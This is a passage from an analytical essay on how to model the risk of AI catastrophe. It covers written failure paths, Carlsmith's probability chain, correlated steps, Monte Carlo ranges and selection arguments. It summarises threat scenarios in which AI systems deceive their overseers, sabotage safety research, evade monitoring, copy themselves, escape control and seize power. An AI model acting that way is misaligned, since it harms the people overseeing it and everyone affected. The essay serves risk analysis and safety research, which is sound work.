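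The sides were much closer on some other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Much of their disagreement about this century is therefore about speed, which a model without dates would leave out.

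The result is a reason to doubt that a formal model will convert sceptics by itself. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with several steps, and a model of a whole failure path is such an argument. One reader of the summary thought this distrust was reasonable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain it, and so needs more steps. A third noted that the concerned side held the opposite view, that survival requires many things to go right.

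But the study is a limited test. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, and undecided officials might have been easier to persuade. Participants also exchanged arguments and forecasts, not a working model whose assumptions they could change. And the sceptics did say what would change their minds: real demonstrations of abilities that theory had predicted. A model could help if its author states in advance which demonstration would raise the estimated risk, and by how much, so that neither side can explain the result away afterwards.

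The journal *Risk Analysis* published the study in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, with a subtitle about the limits of adversarial collaboration. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, suggests that small changes in belief are normal. About 34% reported some change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory. A model can also show when each side's idea holds, as the race model does for the effect of extra competitors.

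No model will settle every disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on AI debates on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts the premises of "doomers" and "boomers" into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Calculation and evidence can help with the factual and causal premises. But two people could agree on every number in a model and still report very different risks if they disagree about whether it counts as a catastrophe when AI takes permanent control and everyone lives on in comfort.

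## Describing the failure path in words

Someone has to describe what happens in an AI catastrophe before anyone can calculate how likely it is. An official trying to prevent the disaster in the race model, for example, could learn very little from the model except how rivalry affects the risk.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, divides a failure path into two parts in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. The development model explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and the risk model explains how that system leads to catastrophe. Shah adds that both parts must use the same notion of a powerful system. A writer would break this rule by assuming that companies build such a system by training today's chatbots further, and then describing a disaster in which the chatbot has a fixed goal and perfect foresight that nothing in its training explains.

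### What a usable description contains

A written failure path is ready for modelling when a critic can point to the step they reject and a modeller can see what to estimate. The seven items below cover most of what both need. The examples build on the earlier story of two companies racing to release a powerful AI system, one of which skips its safety tests.

1. The outcome: who suffers, how badly, and whether people can undo it. "The AI takes control" might mean that it runs one company's computing centres for a week, or every government for good.
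2. The actors and their aims. Both companies want to release first, and the regulator doesn't want the blame for holding back a national industry. If the AI pursues aims of its own, it belongs here too.
3. The AI capabilities assumed. This system must be able to hide its behaviour from engineers and copy itself to other computers. It doesn't have to invent weapons, so the story could come true sooner than one that needs them.
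4. The cause of the harm. Training rewarded the system for appearing to behave well, and the company skipped the tests that would have shown the difference.
5. Why nobody stops it. The engineers, the rival company and the government could each act, so the writer owes the reader a reason why each of them fails.
6. What people would see along the way, such as cancelled tests or an earlier system caught copying its own files.
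7. Where someone could intervene, and when it becomes too late. A law that requires testing helps only before the release.

The reasons nobody stops a disaster can greatly change the estimate of how likely it is. If three groups could each stop it and each fails half the time, independently, only one attempt in eight gets past all three. If they all fail for the same reason, such as trusting the same misleading test, one in two does.

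Companies already use shorter lists of this kind for misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) ask what the system can do, who might abuse it, what that person would do with it and how much damage would follow. Google DeepMind uses the answers to decide which capabilities to test its models for.

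### Disasters without a single culprit

In *Catastrophe through Chaos*, a post from early 2025, Marius Hobbhahn of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research describes in great detail a set of actors who all have a reason to race and can blame someone else for it. He assumes that by 2027 an AI can replace a top researcher at an AI company. Some time later, AI goes from transforming the economy to far exceeding human abilities over a period of six months to three years. At least three companies are within six months of each other. Their safeguards let small accidents through, but none bad enough to make anyone stop. Governments have passed no major safety laws, and military leaders worry more about a rival building such AI first than about losing control of it.

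In Hobbhahn's account, five dangers grow at the same time: a war between countries, misuse by a country or a malicious group, a power grab by a company, a power grab by a country, and an AI that nobody controls. At least one of them ends in irreversible catastrophe. He admits he has no exact story of what goes wrong, and finds this unsatisfying because it leaves him unsure what to work on.

This omission is less of a problem for estimating the risk than for reducing it. Suppose each of the five dangers has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%, and a modeller can calculate this without knowing which one it will be. But in Hobbhahn's account, all five result from the same race. If they tend to end in catastrophe in the same futures, the total could be much closer to 10%, so a modeller would have to ask him how strongly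 they are correlated. Someone who can take on only one project still needs to know which danger to work on.

*It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, sorts the bad outcomes into five overlapping families: catastrophic misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power in a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine. Its author, who is affiliated with OpenAI and Harvard, guesses that if things end badly, it will be through a hot mess, and sketches an example.

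In the sketch, people blame AI for heavy job losses. Public anger slows the building of data centres, computing power runs short, and companies reserve it for their most profitable clients. Terrorists then use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so the best systems serve only national security and the AI companies' own research. Rumours spread about what these systems can do. China stops sharing its models openly and starts a secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

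The sketch ends there, without describing the strike or saying how many people die. It also doesn't explain what would convince a government that it could attack and survive the retaliation, and a sceptic would probably object to that gap. A further problem is that the hot mess family includes any disaster with no single cause, so almost no outcome could show that the author had guessed wrong.

The essay is better on where to intervene, because its author considers how each remedy affects the other families. Restricting access to powerful models makes terrorism harder, but it also concentrates power among those who keep access. In the sketch, the government's restrictions after the attack help start the secret race that ends in war. Someone who modelled only terrorism would see only the benefits of those restrictions.

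In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government a little at a time, without any attack, hostile AI or sudden leap in AI's abilities. Governments and companies now have to take some notice of ordinary people because they depend on people's work, taxes and spending. As AI takes over the work, that dependence weakens. Nobody stops the process because each firm or ministry that hands a task to an AI gains by doing so. Kulveit and colleagues think preventing this would take international coordination, extensive regulation and basic research into how societies could stay under human guidance.

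A path like this has no obvious moment when the catastrophe happens, so a modeller has to choose one. It might be the year in which voters could no longer take back control even if they all wanted to, but nobody would be sure when that year had passed. Two modellers who choose different moments could give very different probabilities of catastrophe by 2050, even if they agree about everything else.

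*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This is a large assumption, because the disruption might itself interrupt progress. In the hot mess sketch, public anger over lost jobs slows the building of data centres within a few steps. A description of a gradual path needs to explain why such a slowdown wouldn't happen or wouldn't help.

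### A path with dates

The most complete of these descriptions, covering all seven items on the checklist, is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own AI research. Early in 2026, its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI help. They improve 4 times as fast in March 2027, when the AI surpasses the best human programmers, and 50 times as fast by September. China steals one of the models in February 2027 and stays close behind.

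The September model, Agent-4, is misaligned because its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, and rewarded honesty only where someone could check it. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging safety research, and an employee leaks a memo about the evidence to the press. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they carry on, the AI builds successors that share its aims, and by 2030 AI systems run almost everything and kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending they pause briefly and switch to a safer design, and humanity survives.

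The team wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. This method can expose difficulties that a looser account would hide. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that the team had tried to write a good ending that would still work if making the AI safe took longer than two or three months. They couldn't find one that seemed realistic, because nobody in the story had a way to slow down for that long. This may partly reflect the team's pessimism, but it gives a modeller reason to treat the length of the leader's head start as important and to ask what would increase it.

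The scenario seldom indicates which details the outcome depends on. One exception is how the AI reasons. From March 2027, its models think in strings of numbers that people can't read. Kokotajlo and his co-authors note that if such systems still reasoned in mostly faithful English, people would find misalignment much easier to notice, and the story would be considerably more optimistic. Lifland regards the biological weapon as one method among many, since AI systems that already run everything could get rid of people in other ways. A similar note on the theft by China would help. If the theft had failed and China had fallen two years behind, the committee might well have voted differently.

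*AI 2027* is specific enough for critics to say exactly where they disagree. The Windows on Theory author finds it fairly realistic about companies and governments but doubts its account of misalignment. He observes that when current models go wrong, the failure is usually related to the task. A model may follow an instruction too literally, or ignore common sense to get the job done, but it doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. While that remains true, one AI can monitor another with little danger that they will conspire. He can't rule out that this will change as models improve, but he expects careful monitoring to give some warning. He and the *AI 2027* team therefore disagree about something researchers can test on each new model, which is far easier to investigate than whether AI will kill everyone.

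### Sorting the paths

Researchers want to know which failure paths share a remedy. In a 2022 post called *Clarifying AI X-risk*, DeepMind's safety team reviewed the published paths to catastrophe from misaligned AI and sorted them by the technical cause of the misalignment and the route from there to disaster. The cause could be faulty feedback during training, or a goal that fitted the training examples but led to the wrong behavior in new situations. The route could be an AI that seeks power, or harmful interactions between many systems. The team also looked for one path that all its members found plausible, and hoped the work would help people choose research projects.

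The following year, an intern at the French organisation EffiSciences objected in *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* that these technical causes were too coarse to represent what some of the original writers had meant. The classification covered only misalignment, so it also left out the case of a terrorist using an obedient AI.

In 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind grouped risks into four areas according to what would reduce them. In misuse, the user is the adversary, so the developer restricts access and watches for abuse. In misalignment, the AI is the adversary, so the developer improves its training and treats it like an employee who might be disloyal. Mistakes have no adversary, and ordinary safety engineering helps. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, where fixing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. The four areas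 don't cover every risk, and they overlap. For example, a misaligned AI might persuade a criminal to help it steal a copy of itself, and the developer would then need the remedies for both misuse and misalignment.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes and structural risks out of the rest of their plan. They consider severe harm from mistakes much less likely, and they think structural risks often need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily supply. That is reasonable for a company's technical plan, but the paths described by Hobbhahn and by Kulveit and colleagues are largely structural, so a company could carry out the whole plan and do little to address either.

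*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm. It then maps a chain of steps from cause to harm so that people can look for a safeguard at each step. The chain is more useful to a modeller than a category label, because a safeguard acts on a particular step.

### Assuming a world like today's

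A writer also has to decide what the rest of the world is like when the dangerous AI arrives. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggests assuming a world much like today's. He calls this nearcasting and compares it to asking where a ship is pointed now before asking where it will end up.

Karnofsky uses the assumption in his 2023 story *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. It begins with customer service chatbots that give false information. Companies train them to stop, which seems to work. Later, more capable systems fake research data and steal money, and companies respond the same way. But this training teaches the systems to avoid getting caught. One character points to a chart on which incidents fall almost to zero as the models grow more powerful. Another replies that the chart would look the same if the systems had become better at hiding.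 By the time researchers can partly read the systems' internal workings and see hints that the systems seek power, AI runs too much of the economy for anyone to stop it.

In the argument over the chart, if incidents would fall whether the AI is honest or deceptive, their fall is no evidence for either. A useful description of what people would see therefore includes some observation that differs between the two cases, which is why the worried character keeps asking about research into the systems' internals.

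Nearcasting avoids much guesswork because the companies, governments and training methods already exist. A modeller can look up how they behave instead of having to predict the politics of 2045. Nearcasting also focuses on the futures in which people have the least time to prepare, where planning now may help most.

On the other hand, if an AI able to transform the world arrives before the world has changed much, the transformation must be abrupt. The assumption therefore excludes futures in which people have decades to adapt, as well as gradual disempowerment, in which society changes a great deal before the worst happens. A nearcast gives the risk only for the case where powerful AI comes soon. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it comes soon, with a 30% risk of catastrophe if it does, and an 80% chance that it comes later, with a 10% risk. The nearcaster will report 30%, but the overall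 risk is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 14%. With other numbers, the later risk could be higher. Nearcasters also have to rewrite the story every year or two as the world changes.

### What each added detail costs

Paul Christiano warned that anything concrete is almost certainly wrong. A story can be unlikely even when each of its details is likely. If it contains ten details, each 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. With twenty such details, it is 12%. Some details lower the probability much more. Lifland put the chance that AI systems would develop the particular goals they have in *AI 2027* at perhaps 10% or 20%, which alone makes the exact story five to ten times less likely.

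Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that this was one reason for writing one. Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, which can make readers more afraid without changing how likely the events are. Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction meant to persuade readers of its authors' view of the future. A reader who wants only the forecast can go back to the checklist and judge how likely each item is without the scenes around it.

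Writers can't avoid the problem by choosing the most likely event at every point. Lifland gave the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any single month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of three years without an extraordinary event is only 0.97³⁶, or about 33%, so at least one is about twice as likely as none. A story built from the best guess for each month would therefore be too calm. Lifland thought that *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events, though adding more would have given critics more to call far-fetched.

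The usual defence is that a scenario stands for a class of futures. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that with unlimited time the team would have shown a range of them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely more heavily on this defence. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers and releases a virus so that people will give it computing power to find a cure. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, they say they chose this story because it was plausible and easy to write, and set it close to the present to avoid inventing decades of history. They argue that the real future will be full of odd details that no reader would accept in fiction, so their story is "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

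Yudkowsky and Soares offer three other ways it could have begun. There might be a breakthrough in long-term memory, or a decade of stagnation before somebody finds a better algorithm. Or AI might improve slowly, with people patching each problem, until one day it can push humanity aside. They think nearly all such paths end in the same place, which would make the ending predictable even though the route is not. But these openings differ on other items of the checklist. The slow one gives people years of visible problems and many chances to intervene, while a sudden breakthrough may give them almost none. The fact that all of them start with misaligned AI is not enough to show that they are equally deadly.

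This defence depends on how often the world stays on course for catastrophe when one of the ten details turns out to be false and something else happens instead. If it does so 80% of the time, each step keeps the world on course with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. If it does so only 20% of the time, the chance is 0.92¹⁰, or 43%. Two people can therefore agree that the exact story has a 35% chance and still disagree by almost a factor of two about the chance of catastrophe.

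Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their story can't settle this, and say their case rests on the arguments in the first part of their book. They also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well, and report that the AI in such stories tends to be unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak. That is a fair challenge, and the *AI 2027* team had similar trouble with its hopeful ending. But both groups were already worried about AI when they judged which stories were realistic. We would learn more if sceptics wrote the hopeful stories, and each side marked the first step it found implausible and said how likely it thought that step was.

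## Building a chain of probabilities

To turn a written failure path into a probability, a modeller multiplies the conditional probabilities of its steps, as in the tree for the two racing companies. For three steps A, B and C,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where the vertical bar stands for "given". This rule holds however the steps depend on one another. The later terms are the hard ones to estimate, because the modeller has to imagine a world in which several surprising things have already happened and work out what else would be true of it.

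### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) contains the best-known chain, the one a forum commenter suggested in answer to Cowen's challenge. It estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". Each probability below assumes that the premises before it are true.

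| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some released systems do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
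| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters in which one of the premises is false, for example if a company releases a dangerous system by accident.

He also explained his numbers, so readers can dispute them one at a time. His main doubt about premise 2 was that collections of specialised systems might do the work just as well without any of them planning in the relevant sense. On premise 3, he expected perfect alignment to be very difficult. But a system only has to behave acceptably in the situations it meets, and he thought ordinary tests would expose many problems unless the system deliberately hid them. On premise 4, he expected smaller failures to come first and give people time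 to react. The $1 trillion in that premise is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so premise 5 has to cover every step between a disaster of that size and the end of human control. He admitted he had not thought much about premise 6.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell what changed his mind. He could have got there by doubling premise 3 to 80%, which would mean he had become much more pessimistic about alignment, or by raising each of the first five premises by about 15% of its value, which would suggest he had become more worried in general. He also warned against relying on the total. When he entered low and high estimates for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

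Other people have put their own numbers into the chain. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% without looking at Carlsmith's estimates, then moved to about 4% after deciding he had set premise 4 too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, gave the six premises 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

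The chain shows that Soares and Carlsmith disagree most on premises 3 and 5. If Carlsmith adopted Soares's numbers for these two alone, his total would rise from 5% to 27%. Much of their dispute over the later premises concerns how people would respond to a first AI disaster. Soares expected them to fail to make use of the warning, noting that governments have not managed to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, although its benefits are doubtful and only a handful of academics defend it. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought that if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people, countries would ban that kind of AI research and might threaten to bomb anyone who continued. Soares conceded that this might be enough, but he doubted that it would happen, because the AI would have to be powerful enough to kill millions and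 still too weak to defeat humanity. This left them with the narrower question of how quickly AI passes through that range.

### Steps that share a cause

The most common mistake in building a chain is to treat linked steps as independent. Suppose a disaster takes two steps, and we don't know whether AI is hard or easy to align. There is a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a probability of 0.8, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a probability of 0.2. Each step has a probability of 0.5 on average, so a modeller who treats them as independent multiplies 0.5 by 0.5 and gets 25%. But the chance that both steps happen is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% if alignment is hard and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% if it is easy. The correct probability is the average of these, 34%.

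The modeller wrongly used 0.5 for the second step. The first step is four times as likely in a hard world as in an easy one, so once it has happened, the chance that we live in a hard world rises from 50% to 80%. The second step then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the probability of both steps is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, or 34%.

The error grows with the length of the chain. With six such steps, multiplying the averages gives 1.6%, while the true figure is 13%. After three steps have gone wrong, the world is almost certainly hard, so the fourth step has a probability of 79%.

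Carlsmith listed this among the biases that might have affected his own estimate, since it is hard to imagine what we would believe after learning that the earlier premises were true. In his replies to Soares, he suggested some things that could link the premises: very fast progress in AI, a generally incompetent response from civilisation, or Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. The last links them as evidence rather than as a cause, because if Yudkowsky's first few predictions came true, we should trust the remaining ones more.

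Carlsmith's remedy is to make the shared cause a separate premise. In the example, the modeller would first estimate the chance that the world is hard, then estimate the probability of each step twice, once for each kind of world. This requires five estimates instead of two, but it makes the modeller state what they think links the steps.

Steps can also make each other less likely. Carlsmith expected serious AI failures to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to use less nuclear power. Suppose two AI disasters each have a 50% chance, but the first would frighten governments into precautions that reduce the chance of the second to 30%. The chance of both is then 15%, and treating them as independent would overstate it as 25%. Premises 4 and 5 are linked in both ways. An AI that causes $1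 trillion of damage is a sign that we live in a hard world, but it also alerts everyone to the danger. A modeller has to decide which effect is stronger before choosing a number for premise 5.

### The objection to long chains

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the number of steps. People who are unsure about a claim and want to look reasonable tend to give it a probability near 50%. Multiplying *n* such probabilities gives about 1 in 2^*n*, whatever the subject, which is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Carlsmith had presented his argument in both three steps and six, and Soares noted that 5% falls between the two results.

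Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Soares's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages and concluded that he would probably fail. Trump got through them all. Whatever carried him through the early stages was likely to help in the later ones, so each success should have raised the estimates for the rest. Soares applied the same reasoning to AI, arguing that if the future follows the first one or two steps that somebody named in advance, that person probably understood something important, and the probabilities of the later steps should move close to 100%.

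Soares's own estimate was lower with six steps (69%) than with three (77%), although he knew about the fallacy and was trying to avoid it. He thought even 77% was probably too low.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. An example is the prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Stating this as a single event doesn't make it more likely, and may hide how much it requires. He also thought that an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least three steps: someone builds the AI, alignment turns out to be a real problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people can have largely separate doubts about each step.

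Carlsmith's three-step version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%, so halving the number of steps did not raise his answer. He acknowledged that this would be better evidence if he had not already spent so long with the six premises and tried to keep the versions consistent. A fairer test would give the three-step version to one group and the six-step version to another.

If the estimates are right, the number of steps doesn't change the result. When someone splits a 40% step in two, the new probabilities must still multiply to 40%, as 80% and 50% do. But a person who hedges on both might write 50% and 50%, which lowers the estimate to 25%, a drop of more than a third, without any new evidence. Soares is therefore right that middling numbers late in a long chain deserve suspicion. But guessing the total directly doesn't remove the bias, and it makes the reasoning harder to check. A modeller can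 do both, by estimating the combined probability of several steps directly and comparing it with the product of their separate estimates.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Open Philanthropy asked several AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities, which varied enormously. In 2023, the Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) used these probabilities to build an interactive version of his chain. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) explains how it works.

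The team built the model in Analytica, a program that displays models as influence diagrams. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Users can click on a node to see its formula, or move a slider to change a probability. The top half of the diagram contains Carlsmith's chain. The lower left contains "outside-view" arguments about AI risk, which are based on comparisons with similar cases: how often past predictions of human extinction were right, how well futurists have predicted new technology, and what has happened to other animals since humans appeared. The lower right combines the chain with these arguments, using weights that the user chooses. Someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments, like the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, can give Carlsmith's chain less weight without having to say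 which step is wrong.

The model replaces each single probability with a range of values centred on the reviewers' median and as wide as their disagreement. To do this, it converts each probability *p* into its log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), applies a bell curve to the log-odds, and converts the results back into probabilities. Log-odds can be any number, whereas a bell curve applied directly to probabilities could extend below 0% or above 100%.

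The computer then picks a value at random from each of the six ranges and multiplies them. In a made-up example, one draw might produce 80%, 90%, 70%, 80%, 60% and 95%, for a product of 23%. The next might produce 40%, 70%, 10%, 50%, 20% and 90%, for a product of 0.25%. Repeating this many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of the products.

With the reviewers' ranges, half of MTAIR's distribution lay below 1%, about a tenth above roughly 15%, and about a twentieth above 27%. The reviewers themselves were more worried than its median suggests. When the team multiplied each reviewer's own six numbers, the median total was 9.15%.

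One likely reason for the difference is that the model draws each premise independently. Suppose one reviewer gives 0.8 to both steps of a two-step chain and another gives 0.2 to both. Their totals are 64% and 4%, which average 34%. If a computer draws each step independently from their answers, it will often combine one reviewer's high estimate with the other's low one. The four possible totals are then 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, which average 25%. This is the same mistake as in the example of the hard and easy worlds. The MTAIR team acknowledged that the estimates are probably correlated and that their model leaves this out.

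The team also found that the results are easy to misread. When they started from Carlsmith's original numbers and widened the range around every premise, the median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, which made it look as if greater uncertainty reduced the risk. A forum writer called Froolow had published a similar calculation that seemed to show the same thing.

The MTAIR team explained why this is an illusion. For two uncertain probabilities *X* and *Y*, the average of their product is

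E[*XY*] = E[*X*] × E[*Y*] + cov(*X*, *Y*),

where E means the average and the covariance, cov(*X*, *Y*), measures how far *X* and *Y* rise and fall together. It is zero if they are independent. In that case, widening the ranges leaves the average total unchanged as long as the average of each range stays the same. The four totals above have a median of 16%, but their average is 25%, exactly what someone certain of 0.5 for each step would get. If each of the four is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the average, so that is the number to use in a decision. The formula also accounts for the earlier mistake. In the hard and easy worlds the covariance is 0.09, which is the whole difference between 25% and 34%.

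MTAIR's result mainly measures how much the reviewers disagreed. It contains no new evidence about AI and gives no basis for deciding which reviewer to believe. The team hoped that a shared model would still help people cooperate, as it had in a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan after a model focused the discussion on particular assumptions and options. That precedent is encouraging, but the platforms already existed and scientists could examine them. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant even to accept his six premises, and left some of their estimates blank.

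### Four layers of survival

Carlsmith described how humanity might lose control. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from how it might survive. They describe four layers of safety, any one of which would be enough:

- *Technical plateau:* scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau:* people ban the research that would make AI that powerful.
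- *Alignment:* AI becomes that powerful, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight:* some systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

The risk is the chance that all four layers fail. The modeller estimates how likely each layer is to fail if the earlier ones have already failed, then multiplies these probabilities. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, the risk is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.01%.

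This is still a chain of steps to disaster, with the labels reversed. One of the examples in Cappelen and colleagues is a person who has more faith in alignment than in the other layers. That person's numbers look like this when written both ways:

| Stage | Step to disaster | Layer of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | AI can become powerful enough: 90% | Science stops it: 10% |
| Cultural plateau | No lasting ban: 80% | A ban holds: 20% |
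| Alignment | Its goals conflict with human survival: 50% | Its goals are harmless: 50% |
| Oversight | People fail to stop it: 60% | People stop it: 40% |
| Total | Disaster: 21.6% | Survival: 78.4% |

The middle column shows four things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and readers may reasonably doubt that they will. In the right-hand column, humanity depends on four safeguards, each with at most a 50% chance of working. Many people would feel safer after reading the first version, although the risk is 21.6% in both.

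Cappelen and colleagues consider this an advantage of their approach, because sceptics now have to explain how humanity will survive as well as criticise other people's stories of disaster. For example, someone who thinks the two plateaus have at most an 80% chance of saving us must allow at least a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI appears. To keep the total risk below 5%, they need at least 75% confidence that alignment or oversight will then work. This is a useful challenge, but it can be posed equally well using a chain of steps to disaster, so relabelling the steps doesn't shift the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues' case has to rest on the evidence they offer against each layer.

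Some of that evidence depends on the long period they consider. They ask whether humanity will survive for a few thousand years, and argue that small failures of oversight would add up. If oversight has a 0.1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the chance of at least one disastrous failure is 63% over a thousand years, but only about 4% between now and 2070. Their totals therefore can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. They also count the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as a failure to survive, but not the loss of political control alone.

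The layers don't answer Soares's objection either. Carlsmith had already reversed the labels in his appendix, where humanity is safe if any one of six things goes right. Soares replied that a person who gives each of these 50% gets a 63 in 64 chance of survival, which is the same low risk as before. To get a higher estimate of risk, someone has to claim that survival needs several things to go right together. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). The chance of getting all three is 22.5%, and each added condition makes disaster look more likely.

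That is a different claim about the world, and it can also be wrong. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive without one of the three conditions, for instance if the problem were easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve. Suppose people survive 30% of the time when at least one condition is missing. The chance of survival then rises from 22.5% to 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3 ≈ 46%. Multiplying the probabilities in a chain gives the chance of reaching an outcome, whether catastrophe or survival, by one route. Other routes add to the outcome's total probability.

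The choice between these structures depends on how a disaster would happen. If many companies could each build a system that kills everyone, survival requires every one of them to be safe, so the chain should be built for survival. If people can catch and correct mistakes at many points, a disaster has to get past all of them, so the chain should be built for disaster. The MTAIR team were unsure which is right and proposed building both. Soares likewise recommended comparing an account of everything that must go wrong with one of everything that must go right. Someone who accepted Carlsmith's 5% for disaster and the illustrative 22.5% for survival would have accounted for only 27.5% of the probability, and would still have to decide how to divide the other 72.5% between the two outcomes.

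## Building an economic or evolutionary model

In an economic or evolutionary model, the modeller tries to derive behaviour from simpler assumptions about what people want and which systems they copy, rather than guessing it as in a chain of probabilities. Dan Hendrycks's argument, which prompted Cowen's request in April 2023, is useful for showing what this involves because he made it entirely in words.

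### Hendrycks's argument and Cowen's two assumptions

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. From this, he concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish and have no motive to cooperate with humans.

Natural selection occurs when the members of a population differ, some of the differences help them leave more copies, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks thinks AI development will meet these conditions because companies will use many different systems, drop those that do badly and copy those that do well. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, calls a trait selfish if it expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI can be selfish in this sense without caring about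 itself. For example, an AI that helps engineers build successors that are more intelligent but harder to understand is selfish, because people lose some control.

In Hendrycks's main example, some companies tell their AI never to break the law, while less responsible ones tell it not to get caught. The two kinds of AI may behave identically most of the time, but the second has more options, which occasionally gives it an advantage. Companies that use it do better, so others adopt it. Managers who have seen no mistakes for months also stop checking its work, to save money. Hendrycks thinks it wouldn't be enough for some developers to build altruistic AIs, since less altruistic AIs would outcompete them. This evolution could also be fast, because millions of AI generations could pass within one human lifetime.

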